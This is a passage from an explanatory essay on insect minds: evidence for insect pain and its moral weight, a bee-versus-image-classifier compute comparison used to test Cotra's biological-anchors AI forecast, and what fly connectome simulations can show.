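Another experiment shows why that impression is unreliable. Many animals stop trying to escape electric shocks after a series they could not avoid, and psychologists call this learned helplessness. It looks like despair, but it also occurs in headless cockroaches, so Chittka and colleagues accept that it is not necessarily evidence of feeling. They add that antidepressants relieve helplessness in some intact insects but are unlikely to do so in an animal whose brain is disconnected. If so, the same behaviour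 could have different causes in different animals, only some of them relevant to feeling.

### What the experiments can reach

All these findings bear more directly on access than on experience. The first three criteria concern whether signals of harm reach parts of the brain that could use them. The other five concern how the animal uses those signals, or how drugs change that use. A bee that puts up with heat for better sugar must have information about both available when she chooses, but her choice doesn't establish whether the heat also hurts her.

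Weighing options or responding to a stimulus may not require consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position. Few people think the program minds losing the bishop. Cruse and Schilling describe an experiment in which people learned to press a button when they saw a single square, but not when they saw two squares, one on each side of that position. When the single square appeared for about 0.03 seconds and the pair followed, people said they had seen only the pair, but they still pressed the button.

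Klein and Barron are cautious about behavioural evidence, even from Barron's own work. Barron and a colleague had trained honeybees on a visual task, rewarding correct choices with sugar and punishing wrong ones with bitter quinine. The bees could also leave without choosing, and they did so more often when the choice was hard. Some researchers treat this behaviour in mammals as a sign that the animal knows it is unsure. But a bee might leave just because neither option attracts her more than the other. Klein and Barron concluded that no behavioural test could show by itself which animals have experiences, and that researchers also need to know how the brain produces the behaviour. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, is more pessimistic and says we have no empirical method for answering the question.

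Still, the experiments have changed the debate. In 1984 a widely cited paper argued against insect pain partly because insects seemed largely pre-programmed, with little scope for learning from harm. That argument no longer works, because insects learn about harm in several ways. For example, fruit flies can link a smell with harm that follows after a gap, according to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*. This doesn't show that insects feel pain, but anyone who was confident that they feel nothing because they were inflexible should now be less confident.

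### A "realistic possibility"

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It states that there is a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects". An earlier declaration, signed in Cambridge in 2012, named mammals, birds and octopuses but not insects. "Realistic possibility" could mean a chance of 5% or 50%, so people who disagree a great deal about insects can all sign the 2024 declaration.

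In his book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch discusses what governments should do about such possibilities. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence that it might be sentient is too strong to ignore responsibly, and good enough for people to work out what might harm it and how to prevent that. He considers all adult insects candidates because they all have a central complex. Birch thinks it is reckless to put a candidate at risk of suffering without considering precautions. He thinks the precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and wants panels of ordinary citizens to decide what is proportionate.

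Birch leaves insect larvae off the list because their central complex is not fully developed, but he calls them a priority for research. Yet the 2022 review, which he co-wrote, found that some young flies met three or four of the criteria for pain. Whether larvae can feel pain matters because farms that raise flies for animal feed usually kill them at that stage. In *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence*, Gibbons, Crump and Chittka (2022) put the number of insects killed each year for food and feed at a trillion or more, compared with about 79 billion farmed mammals and birds.

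Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that we should take insects seriously but doubt that "be cautious" tells us what to do. They imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. Someone mainly afraid of ignoring suffering might save the ants, someone mainly afraid of sacrificing a person for creatures that may feel nothing would save the neighbour, and both could call their choice cautious. They also think Birch's citizens' panels would inevitably favour people. No panel would vote to demolish London to save the insects that die there, but it is unclear which of Birch's principles rules that out.

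### Multiplying small numbers by a very large one

There are about 10^19 insects, or ten billion billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that insects are sentient and that, if they are, each has a millionth of a person's capacity for pleasure and pain. Suppose also that moral importance is proportional to that capacity and that we can add it up across individuals. Then insects together count for as much as

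10^19 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 10^12

people, or a trillion. There are about 8 billion people, so insects would outweigh humanity by more than a hundred to one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use these figures for the chance and the weight. The other rows of the table change one or both of them.

| Chance that insects are sentient | Weight of one insect if they are | Total, in people | Compared with humanity |
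|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One millionth | 1 trillion | 125 times as much |
| 1% | One millionth | 100 billion | 12.5 times as much |
| 10% | One billionth | 1 billion | One eighth as much |
| 1% | One billionth | 100 million | One eightieth as much |

More experiments on pain might move a reasonable person's estimate of the chance that insects feel it from 1% to 10%, or from 10% to 50%. The result depends mainly on the weight given to an insect's pain, which is far more uncertain and which no experiment described here measures. Basing the weight on the number of neurons would put a fruit fly at about 1/600,000 of a person, but nobody has shown that twice as many neurons means twice as much pain.

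It also depends on adding up tiny amounts of welfare, which many people reject. Klein and Barron mention the alternative that insects belong to a lower tier, so that we should prefer them to plants but prefer mammals to any number of insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not say whether we should accept the conclusion or treat it as a reason to reject the principles that lead to it. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose work they review, calls a version of it the "rebugnant conclusion". Sebo accepts it in principle, but thinks there are practical reasons for people to look after themselves first for now.

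The arithmetic is less alarming when applied to a particular decision. With the same 10% probability and one-millionth weight, the trillion insects killed each year for food and feed would count for as much as 100,000 people. That would be a strong reason to find out how to kill them less painfully, which would not require anything as drastic as demolishing a city.

### A machine that passes the same test

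A programmer could make a robot choose feeders roughly as the bumblebees did. The program could take the percentage of sugar in each feeder, subtract 15 if the feeder is hot, and go to the one with the highest score. A hot feeder with 40% sugar would score 25, so the robot would choose it over a cool feeder with 10% or 20% sugar, but not over one with 30% or 40%. If the program added some randomness, the robot's choices would shift gradually, as the bees' did.

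Nobody would think that this subtraction hurts. The bee's choice is better evidence of pain because she also has nociceptors and a brain that combines information from different senses, and she shares a distant ancestor with animals that almost certainly feel pain. The robot would make the same choices without any of these. A machine could also pass harder tests, such as flying home or moving a ball to stand on, without them. If it passed every such test, it would perform at the level of a bee, but we would still not know whether the bee or the machine feels anything.

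## What happened when a bee was measured against an image classifier?

In 2021 Eleni Shor, under the username guicost, published a study comparing honeybees with an image classifier. The bees did somewhat worse than the program at sorting pictures into categories and, by Shor's estimate, used about a thousand times as much compute. Garfinkel liked this test at first glance. Unlike most earlier comparisons, it specified the insect, the machine and the task.

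Shor, an intern at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to check a claim that a researcher there had made in a forecast.

### The forecast behind the study

The researcher was Ajeya Cotra, who tried to forecast transformative AI in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She meant AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she defined it more precisely as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 as it does now.

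Cotra used biological anchors, which are estimates of the compute an AI system needs, based on the estimated compute of an animal's brain. She started from 10^15 FLOP per second for the human brain and guessed that a transformative system built in 2020 would need ten times as much, because things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For example, an eye is smaller than a camera, sees more detail and takes less energy to make.

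Moravec had also used brains to make forecasts about computers, but Cotra thought such forecasts left out the compute needed to find the right program. A computer as powerful as a brain is no use until someone has trained a system to run on it. She used six anchors to estimate how much compute training would take. The lowest was the compute a human brain uses while growing up, 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10^24 FLOP. The highest was all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons first evolved. Three anchors in between assumed ordinary machine learning and ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending mostly on how long a system has to act before it finds out whether it succeeded. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.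 The median date was about 2050.

All of this depends on a brain's compute being a reasonable guide to how much compute a machine needs. In support of that assumption, Cotra wrote that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute. If machines had needed a million times a bee's compute to see as well as a bee, we would have little reason to expect a human brain's compute to be enough for human abilities.

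### Learning a category from one example

Shor tested the claim on few-shot classification, in which the learner gets only a few labelled examples of each category. For example, someone who has never seen farm animals might look at two labelled pictures each of cats, lambs and pigs, then have to name the animal in a new picture. Researchers call this a three-way two-shot task because it has three categories with two examples each. By comparison, ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, has roughly a thousand pictures per category.

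Comparing brains and computers on some tasks, such as addition, would not have helped estimate how much compute a machine needs to do a scientist's job. A person takes a couple of seconds to add two numbers, and on Cotra's figure the brain could perform a couple of quadrillion operations in that time, while a computer needs only one operation. Few-shot learning seemed more relevant, because a machine that was very good at picking up new tasks could learn the economically important ones.

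Shor admitted that this argument was not very strong, and that the main reason for choosing few-shot classification was that researchers had already published results on it for both bees and machines. That is a sensible way to choose a first test, but the result may not be typical of what bees and machines can do, because bee researchers publish tasks that bees can learn in a maze and AI researchers publish tasks that are easy to score.

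### The bees in the maze

The bee results came from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A honeybee flew into a chamber where she saw a sample picture, then through a hole in the picture into a second chamber. From there she could look through a transparent wall at four pictures on the far side of a third chamber. Each had a tube in the middle, but only the tube in the matching picture led to sugar solution. The researchers counted the first tube she landed on as her answer.

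The four pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training the bees saw only one picture of each kind, and the correct picture was identical to the sample. Every ten minutes the researchers changed the sample and shuffled the four pictures, so going back to the same place didn't help. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

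In a harder test, the sample was still one of the training pictures, but the four choices were new. A bee that had just seen a star-shaped flower had to pick a different star-shaped flower, sometimes in another colour. Training had rewarded only exact matches, so the bees had to extend the rule themselves. They were again right about 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. When all the pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, so they weren't finding the sugar by smell. They could still match pictures by category when the choices were printed in grey, so they weren't just matching colours. In a separate experiment, bees learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, so they weren't grouping pictures just because they couldn't see the difference.

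The researchers did not find out which features the bees used. Every landscape had a horizon with sky above it, so a bee could have matched landscapes by looking for one long horizontal edge. That would still be a way of sorting pictures, but it may have little in common with a person's idea of a landscape.

Shor describes the task as one-shot because the bees trained on one picture per category, but they saw those pictures on dozens of visits. Shor was not confident about the reason, but guessed that the bees needed the repetition more to work out what the experimenters wanted than to learn the categories. The sugar also stayed in place during the tests to keep the bees coming back. Each bee made about 28 visits in one test and could have learned something from those rewards. To limit this, the researchers split the tests into bouts of about two visits per bee, with more of the original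 training in between.

The pictures must have looked very blurred to the bees. Shor estimated that a bee's eye has a resolution of about 100 by 100 pixels. From the second chamber, each picture filled only a small part of the bee's view, about 20 by 20 pixels, which is less than a typical icon on a computer screen. This may explain why the bees scored only 60% even when the right answer was identical to the sample. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the study, suggested that the score might instead understate how well bees see. A bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but land on the right tube only 60% of the time because it sometimes wants to do something else.

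### Finding a machine to compare

Shor wanted machine results on similarly small pictures and chose CIFAR-FS, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in a hundred categories. Programs tested on it usually choose among five categories, but the bees had chosen among four, so Shor estimated what the bees would have scored with a fifth option. The calculation treats a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one per category, that all make mistakes at the same rate. An error rate that gives 60% accuracy with four categories gives about 55% with five.

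A simpler assumption leads to nearly the same place. If a bee knows the answer some of the time and otherwise guesses, a score of 60% with four options means that she knows it 47% of the time:

0.47 + 0.53 × 1/4 ≈ 0.60

With five options she would score

0.47 + 0.53 × 1/5 ≈ 0.58

so the conversion makes little difference to the comparison.

The programs on the list Shor consulted scored between about 70% and 90%. Shor picked the one closest to the bees, a model that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues had published in 2019, which scored 72.8%, nearly 18 points more than the bees. However, the program's pictures had about two and a half times as many pixels, and Shor thought they were probably easier to tell apart, because two of the bees' four categories were flowers. Shor judged that a precise comparison would be difficult and not very useful, and treated the two as roughly comparable. This seems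 fair as long as "comparable" is meant loosely, since nobody gave the bees and the program the same pictures.

### The compute arithmetic

The program first turns a picture into a list of features, using a twelve-layer neural network called ResNet-12. A much simpler step then uses the features to choose a category. Nearly all the compute goes into the first step. Shor estimated its cost from a related eighteen-layer network, which needs about 500 million FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, by scaling for the number of layers and the size of the picture:

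500 million × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 27 million FLOP

Shor's formula has 122 where it should have 112, which gives about 23 million. Shor rounded this to 20 million. The error hardly affects the result.

Shor estimated the bee's computation using a method from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), the source of Cotra's brain estimate. The method adds up the computation needed to reproduce the effect of each signal passed on by a synapse and to work out when each neuron fires. For the human brain, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match what the brain can do.

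A honeybee's million or so neurons have around a billion synapses, according to AI Impacts' *Bugs cognitive capabilities*. Shor assumed that each synapse fires 0.3 times a second on average, that each firing costs 10 FLOP, and that each neuron needs another 10,000 FLOP per second:

- Synapses: 1 billion × 0.3 × 10 = 3 billion FLOP per second
- Neurons: 1 million × 10,000 = 10 billion FLOP per second

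The total is 13 billion FLOP per second, about 260 times what Moravec's scale gives for a brain of that weight.

Only part of the brain works on the pictures. Shor counted the mushroom bodies, which contain about a third of a bee's neurons, and so reduced the figure to about 4 billion. The last input is how long a bee takes to choose. Zhang and colleagues did not report this, but about ten bees made two visits each in ten minutes, which allows at most 30 seconds a visit if they took turns. Shor guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that five of those seconds went on the choice:

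4 billion FLOP per second × 5 seconds = 20 billion FLOP

This is a thousand times the program's 20 million.

### How firm is the thousandfold difference?

Carlsmith gave ranges for the compute needed per synapse and per neuron, and Shor used values from the middle of those ranges. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest values. The numbers of neurons and synapses, the one-third share and the five seconds stay the same.

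| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per firing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP per neuron per second | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Whole brain, FLOP per second | 200 million | 13 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| One choice by the bee, FLOP | 330 million | 20 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Bee's compute divided by the program's | 17 | 1,000 | 90,000 |

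The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, so the true ratio probably lies well inside these limits. But most of the middle estimate comes from the computation needed to determine when neurons fire, which is the least certain input. Its highest value is ten thousand times its lowest. Carlsmith's figures are also for human neurons. Shor was very unsure whether they apply to bees, whose synapses may fire more often, since small animals tend to see faster changes than large ones.

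The program's compute looks like the easy half of the comparison, but Shor's figure for it is probably much too low. Shor acknowledged that counting operations from the network's published design would be more accurate than scaling from another network. ResNet-12 has wider layers than the eighteen-layer network and shrinks the picture later, so it does more work per pixel. In its last layer it calculates 640 features at each of 16 positions, and every one of them draws on 640 earlier features in a 3-by-3 patch. That takes

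16 × 640 × 640 × 9 ≈ 59 million multiplications

which is already about three times Shor's figure for the whole network. All twelve layers together need about 500 million multiplications and as many additions, or a billion FLOP. The bee then uses about 20 times as much compute as the program. With the low and high values from the table, the ratio runs from a third to about 1,800, so the bee could even be the more efficient of the two.

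Shor also counted the program's work on only one picture, but a bee making a choice has looked at a sample and up to four candidates. Counting five pictures for the program would reduce the ratio by another factor of five.

On the other hand, engineers can often reduce the compute a network like this needs. One commenter pointed out that storing its numbers less precisely, or skipping connections that hardly matter, can cut the compute by a factor of ten or more with a small loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues were trying to get a high score and had little reason to save compute. So the ratio depends partly on which program one picks and how hard anyone has tried to make it more efficient.

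### What the bee's brain was also doing

Shor thought the comparison was unfair to bees mainly because it counted compute that they use for other things. A bee's brain also has to judge distances, detect movement, control flight and remember the way home, while the program only sorts pictures. An animal that had evolved only to sort pictures would probably need less compute, much as four simulated neurons are enough to judge small quantities.

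Carlsmith had faced a similar problem when comparing human vision with image classifiers, and guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. If the same shares applied to a bee's mushroom bodies, Shor's thousandfold ratio would fall to between 3 and 100. These shares are guesses about a different organ in a different animal, but they show how much the ratio depends on what share of its mushroom bodies a bee uses for the task, which nobody has established.

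Shah agreed that this was a serious bias and added that the bees probably had a more general skill. A program trained on photographs may fail on drawings of the same objects, but Shah expected bees to cope with them. Another commenter recalled that bees seemed to have narrow abilities and to be bad at abstract shapes. Shor replied that bees are good at abstract shapes. The study cites an experiment in which bees sorted abstract patterns by symmetry with about 85% accuracy.

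Shah then estimated what the study implied for transformative AI. Taken at face value, Shor's figure suggested that a transformative system would need a thousand times less compute than a human brain. Shah changed this to twenty times less, because a system that transforms the economy would need a fairly broad understanding of the world and so could not save as much compute by specialising as an image classifier can. The reasoning is sound, but no calculation supports the number twenty, which Shah called a wild guess.

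### Learning, training and evolution

The bees did better on the number of examples, since they trained on four pictures, while the program had trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures of other things before anyone tested it on new categories. On Chollet's measure, the number of examples and the bees' prior knowledge would both matter more than the compute. A foraging bee has already seen plenty of flowers, and her visual system evolved partly for finding them. Shor noted that the bees did no better on the flowers than on the other pictures, which suggests that this background helped less than one might expect.

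The compute figures leave all of this out because they cover only the compute used to make one choice, after the program had finished training and the bee had grown up. One commenter objected that most of the resources go into training. Including training would add a large amount of compute to the program's total, but then one would have to decide whether the bee's total should include only her own life so far or also hundreds of millions of years of insect evolution. Cotra faced the same question about people, which is why her lifetime and evolution anchors are so far apart.

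Shor's decision to leave out training is defensible, because the claim being tested was about the compute needed to run a system. But the conclusion that "the program is more efficient" would then apply only to running the program.

Comparing a different quantity changes the result again. The post *GPT-175bee* compares a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with synapses, and counts a billion of either as one bee. GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, comes to 175 bees, and the human neocortex to 140,000. Lee's program has about 12 million parameters, or roughly a hundredth of a bee, which is a smaller gap than Shor's thousandfold one. Nobody knows whether a parameter does as much as a synapse.

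### From 2050 to 2035, and what happened to the forecast

Shor put the thousandfold figure into Cotra's model and left everything else unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor called this calculation naive and advised moving the median only to about 2045. Shah arrived at roughly the same date.

Even the smaller change rests on the large assumption that the difference between a bee and a program at sorting pictures also applies to a person and a machine at running an economy. Shor also concluded, with less need for assumptions, that the study gave Cotra's approach some support. The difference could have been a factor of a billion, which would have made brains nearly useless as a guide to machines, but it was no larger than the uncertainty about brains themselves. This conclusion is reasonable, though one task with one insect could not support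 the approach very strongly.

Both the program and the forecast are now out of date. Even in early 2021, newer programs scored closer to the bees than the one Shor chose did. Around then, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, by Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, described biological anchors as the best available way to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median estimate to 2040. The next year she told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the report had been a somewhat conservative argument about a "really brute-force, kind of dumb way" of training AI. She had written it for readers who doubted that transformative AI was at all plausible within a couple of decades.

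Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, examines why the forecast was too late. Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her main error was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. As a result, effective training compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. Over six years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 700, nearly as large as the whole difference Shor found between the bee and the program.

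Alexander thinks the anchors held up well, since keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Neither side can prove its case yet, because nobody will know how much compute such a system needs until someone builds one. But Alexander's figures show that a forecaster could have estimated the brain's compute perfectly and still been wrong about the date by decades.

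Forecasters now rely much less on comparisons with brains. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she bases her forecasts on how long software tasks take a human expert. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best models would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March the best measured model had already reached about 12 hours, and she raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes another forecasting model first built on the same kind of measurement.

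In 2021 Cotra told Filan that she distrusted forecasts based on what AI could already do, because people could not agree on how to measure progress. Progress might mean matching everything a bee can do, then a fish, a bird and a primate, or it might mean automating 0.1% of jobs, then 1%, then 10%. Software tasks can be measured by how many hours they take a human, but insects can't be placed on that scale.

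### One task

A commenter on Shor's study thought it would be more revealing to ask how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by combining many programs, for instance in a drone that lived like a bee. That test would be closer to what people seem to mean by insect-level intelligence, but much harder to score. Shor could score the bee and the program as percentages because the task was so narrow. Those percentages don't rank the two by intelligence, because such a ranking would depend on which other tasks were included and how they were weighted. The bees also found their way to the maze, flew through it and carried the sugar home, none of which affected their score.

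## Would a software copy of a fly's brain settle the matter?

Anyone who compares an insect with a machine has to choose the tasks, and the choice can decide the result. A perfect software copy of the insect's brain seems to avoid this problem. It would do what the insect does on every task, so it would be as intelligent as the insect however intelligence is defined. Some people now treat making such a copy as a practical project, because researchers have mapped the whole central nervous system of a fruit fly.

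### How researchers map a brain

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers soak the brain in heavy metals so that the cell membranes stand out, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, which Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024, came from about 7,000 slices of a female's brain. Software traces each neuron from one image to the next, but it sometimes cuts a neuron in two or joins two together, so people have to check its work. Checking the first version of the female map took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). A later map of a male took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

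The female fly's brain has 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The male map has about 166,700 neurons, but it also covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, *Cell*, 2026). *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) gives about 50 million synapses for the female and 124 million for the male. The two mapping teams used different software to detect synapses, so these totals don't show that males have more than twice as many.

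A connectome records which neurons connect and at how many synapses. Software can also predict, from the brain images used to map these connections, which chemical each neuron releases and therefore whether it excites or inhibits its partners. But the images don't show how strongly each synapse acts, how easily each neuron fires, or how connections change when the fly learns. They also don't show the effects of chemicals that some neurons release outside these connections. These chemicals drift through the brain and change the responses of many other neurons, for example when the fly is hungry.

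Small errors in the connection strengths can matter a lot. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes 16 small networks that had learned to remember a heading. Some had the wiring of the fly's internal compass, and others had shuffled wiring. Their typical error was 3 degrees. Changing the connection strengths by 1%, in the most harmful combination, raised it to 21 degrees. A living fly presumably has some way of coping with such changes, but the map doesn't show what it is.

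A copy would also be of one particular fly at the moment it died, and flies differ from one another. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the female map with an earlier, partial map of another fly. Strong connections were mostly the same in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied surprisingly widely, and one fly had almost twice as many of the most common type of mushroom body cell as the other.

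### What the wiring can predict

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a very simple simulation of the female brain, with 127,400 neurons that all follow the same rules:

1. Each neuron has a voltage that starts at −52 millivolts and drifts back there when the neuron receives no input.
2. When a neuron fires, it raises the voltage of its partners if it is excitatory and lowers it if it is inhibitory. The more synapses it has with a partner, the larger the effect.
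3. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and then resets. By the model's equations, a resting neuron needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at once to get there.
4. The researchers switch on some sensory neurons, such as those that taste sugar, and see which other neurons fire.

The researchers adjusted only one number to make the model work, the strength of a synapse, and used the same value for every synapse in the brain.

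When researchers switched on the sugar neurons in a software copy of a fly's brain, a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The researchers also tested the model's predictions on living flies, using light to switch on one type of neuron at a time. Of 106 types, the model predicted that 11 would make a fly extend its mouthpart, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. A separate experiment confirmed the model's prediction that certain taste neurons would discourage feeding, although biologists had thought they attracted flies to food. The model also identified the neurons already known to make a fly groom its antennae.

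Of the model's 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were right. That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because 106 of the predictions were about whether a type of neuron affects the mouthpart, and most types don't. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, compared with the model's 95%. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84% of the time, which is still remarkable for such crude simulated neurons.

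But these predictions concern which neurons take part in a few simple reactions. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them before then has no effect. Some of the model's wrong predictions involved inhibitory neurons. It also leaves out hunger and learning, so it can't do what the bees in the earlier experiments did.

### Giving the simulation a body

A realistic virtual fly does not need a fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated body that walks and flies, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network trained to imitate recordings of real flies.

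In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes something much more modest. The team connected Shiu's model to an existing simulated body, and the program passes signals between the two every 15 milliseconds. More than a thousand neurons carry commands out of a fly's brain, but the program reads only a handful of them, such as two for steering and one for walking forward. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and the fly's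 simulated vision hardly affects what it does.

Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Brunton and her team released a "digital sphinx", a simulated fly's body attached to the wiring of a roundworm. They trained an artificial network to turn the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the sphinx walked. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body as Eon did. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

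Turaga's criticism applies best to the walking. The link between tasting sugar and feeding has better support because it comes from Shiu's earlier model. Shuffling the connection strengths in that model nearly always broke the link.

### Testing against a rewired brain

Other researchers have compared the fly's wiring with a rewired version, in which each neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections but gets new partners at random. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained both versions to control a simulated body. Cho and colleagues used the male map for two tasks that no fly has faced. One was adding two numbers that total up to 100. In the other, the network received two simulated touches on the fly's legs and had to match them to an English sentence that described them in the right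 order.

| Task | Fly's wiring | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Walking straight, error in direction | 5.0° | 7.8° |
| Sharpest turn, error in direction | 8.3° | 13.6° |
| Addition, correct answers | 93% | 68% |
| Matching touches to sentences (17% by chance) | 62% | 44% |

The fly's wiring did better on every task, but the rewired version could also walk and add. Flies don't add two-digit numbers, so the addition results suggest that the advantage has little to do with copying a fly's mind. Cho's team kept only the pattern of connections and trained all 25.6 million connection strengths from scratch. The fly's wiring may be a good starting point for many kinds of network. About 30% of the connections in the male map are matched by one running the other way, compared with about 0.5% after rewiring. Two-way connections could help a network retain information while it computes an answer.

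These comparisons can also be unfair to the rewired network. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) points out that modellers often adjust the unknown settings until the fly's wiring works, then give the rewired version the same settings. In one of Liu's models of the mushroom bodies, the version with the fly's wiring scored 9 percentage points higher on odour memory than a shuffled version. When Liu allowed only settings that fit recordings from real flies, it scored 9 points lower than the shuffled version. With the most realistic setting, it could not learn at all. Real flies can learn, so something must be wrong with the model. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that the advantage of the fly's wiring in vision disappeared under fairer controls.

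Some of the advantages remained after Liu's checks. Keeping reward and punishment signals separate, as the fly's wiring does, helped the model learn however Liu compared the networks. The wiring therefore explains part of what a fly can do, but a network with the same wiring may still work very differently from a fly.

### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used the male map to steer a fly in the game Minecraft, and within a day millions of people had watched the results. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) describes other versions that played Doom and Beat Saber, parked a car and traded bitcoin.

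A fly has no neurons for firing a gun in Doom, so the programmer has to decide which neurons respond to the screen and which ones control the game. According to Gizmodo, the software engineer Alex Wormuth's version stimulates sensory neurons with each frame of the game, then converts the network's activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal.

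These added layers can produce most of the system's skill at the game. Suppose an output layer takes the activity of 1,000 neurons as input, and training sets the weight given to each one. If the neurons respond to the game in varied enough ways, some weighted sum of their activity will often be close to the right move, even if the neurons are connected at random. Engineers have used random networks this way since the early 2000s.

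Mineault looked for the code behind the demonstrations and found that most of those he could check did not show a complete loop from sensing to movement. One demonstration used Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The demonstration's creator said it was overtrained on one track, did not work on others and made little use of what the fly saw. A track is the same every time, so a network that can produce a repeatable pattern of activity could learn when to slice without seeing the blocks.

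The obvious control would be to train a rewired network on Doom with the same added layers. The people who made these demonstrations do not seem to have reported trying this. If the rewired network played just as well, the fly's particular wiring would have given no advantage. If it played worse, that would be evidence that the fly's wiring is useful for Doom, but it wouldn't show that the program was as intelligent as a fly.

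### Forty years with the worm

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a complete wiring diagram of a much smaller animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The worm has 302 neurons, about one for every 550 in the male fly map. OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011, and several groups have built virtual worms that crawl convincingly. But nobody has built one that does everything a real worm does, including learning.

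Shiu and colleagues mention experiments on living worms in which the wiring alone was a poor guide to how activity spread between neurons. One reason is that worms rely heavily on chemical signals that bypass the wiring. For example, serotonin makes a worm tend to stay in one patch of food and another chemical, PDF, makes it roam, though the worm's wiring is the same in both cases.

The worm shows that a simulation can remain incomplete decades after the map is finished, but a fly won't necessarily take another forty years. Most of the worm's neurons vary their signals smoothly instead of firing pulses, so they may be harder to model than their number suggests. Shiu's results also indicate that wiring alone predicts more in the fly.

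### What a perfect copy would prove

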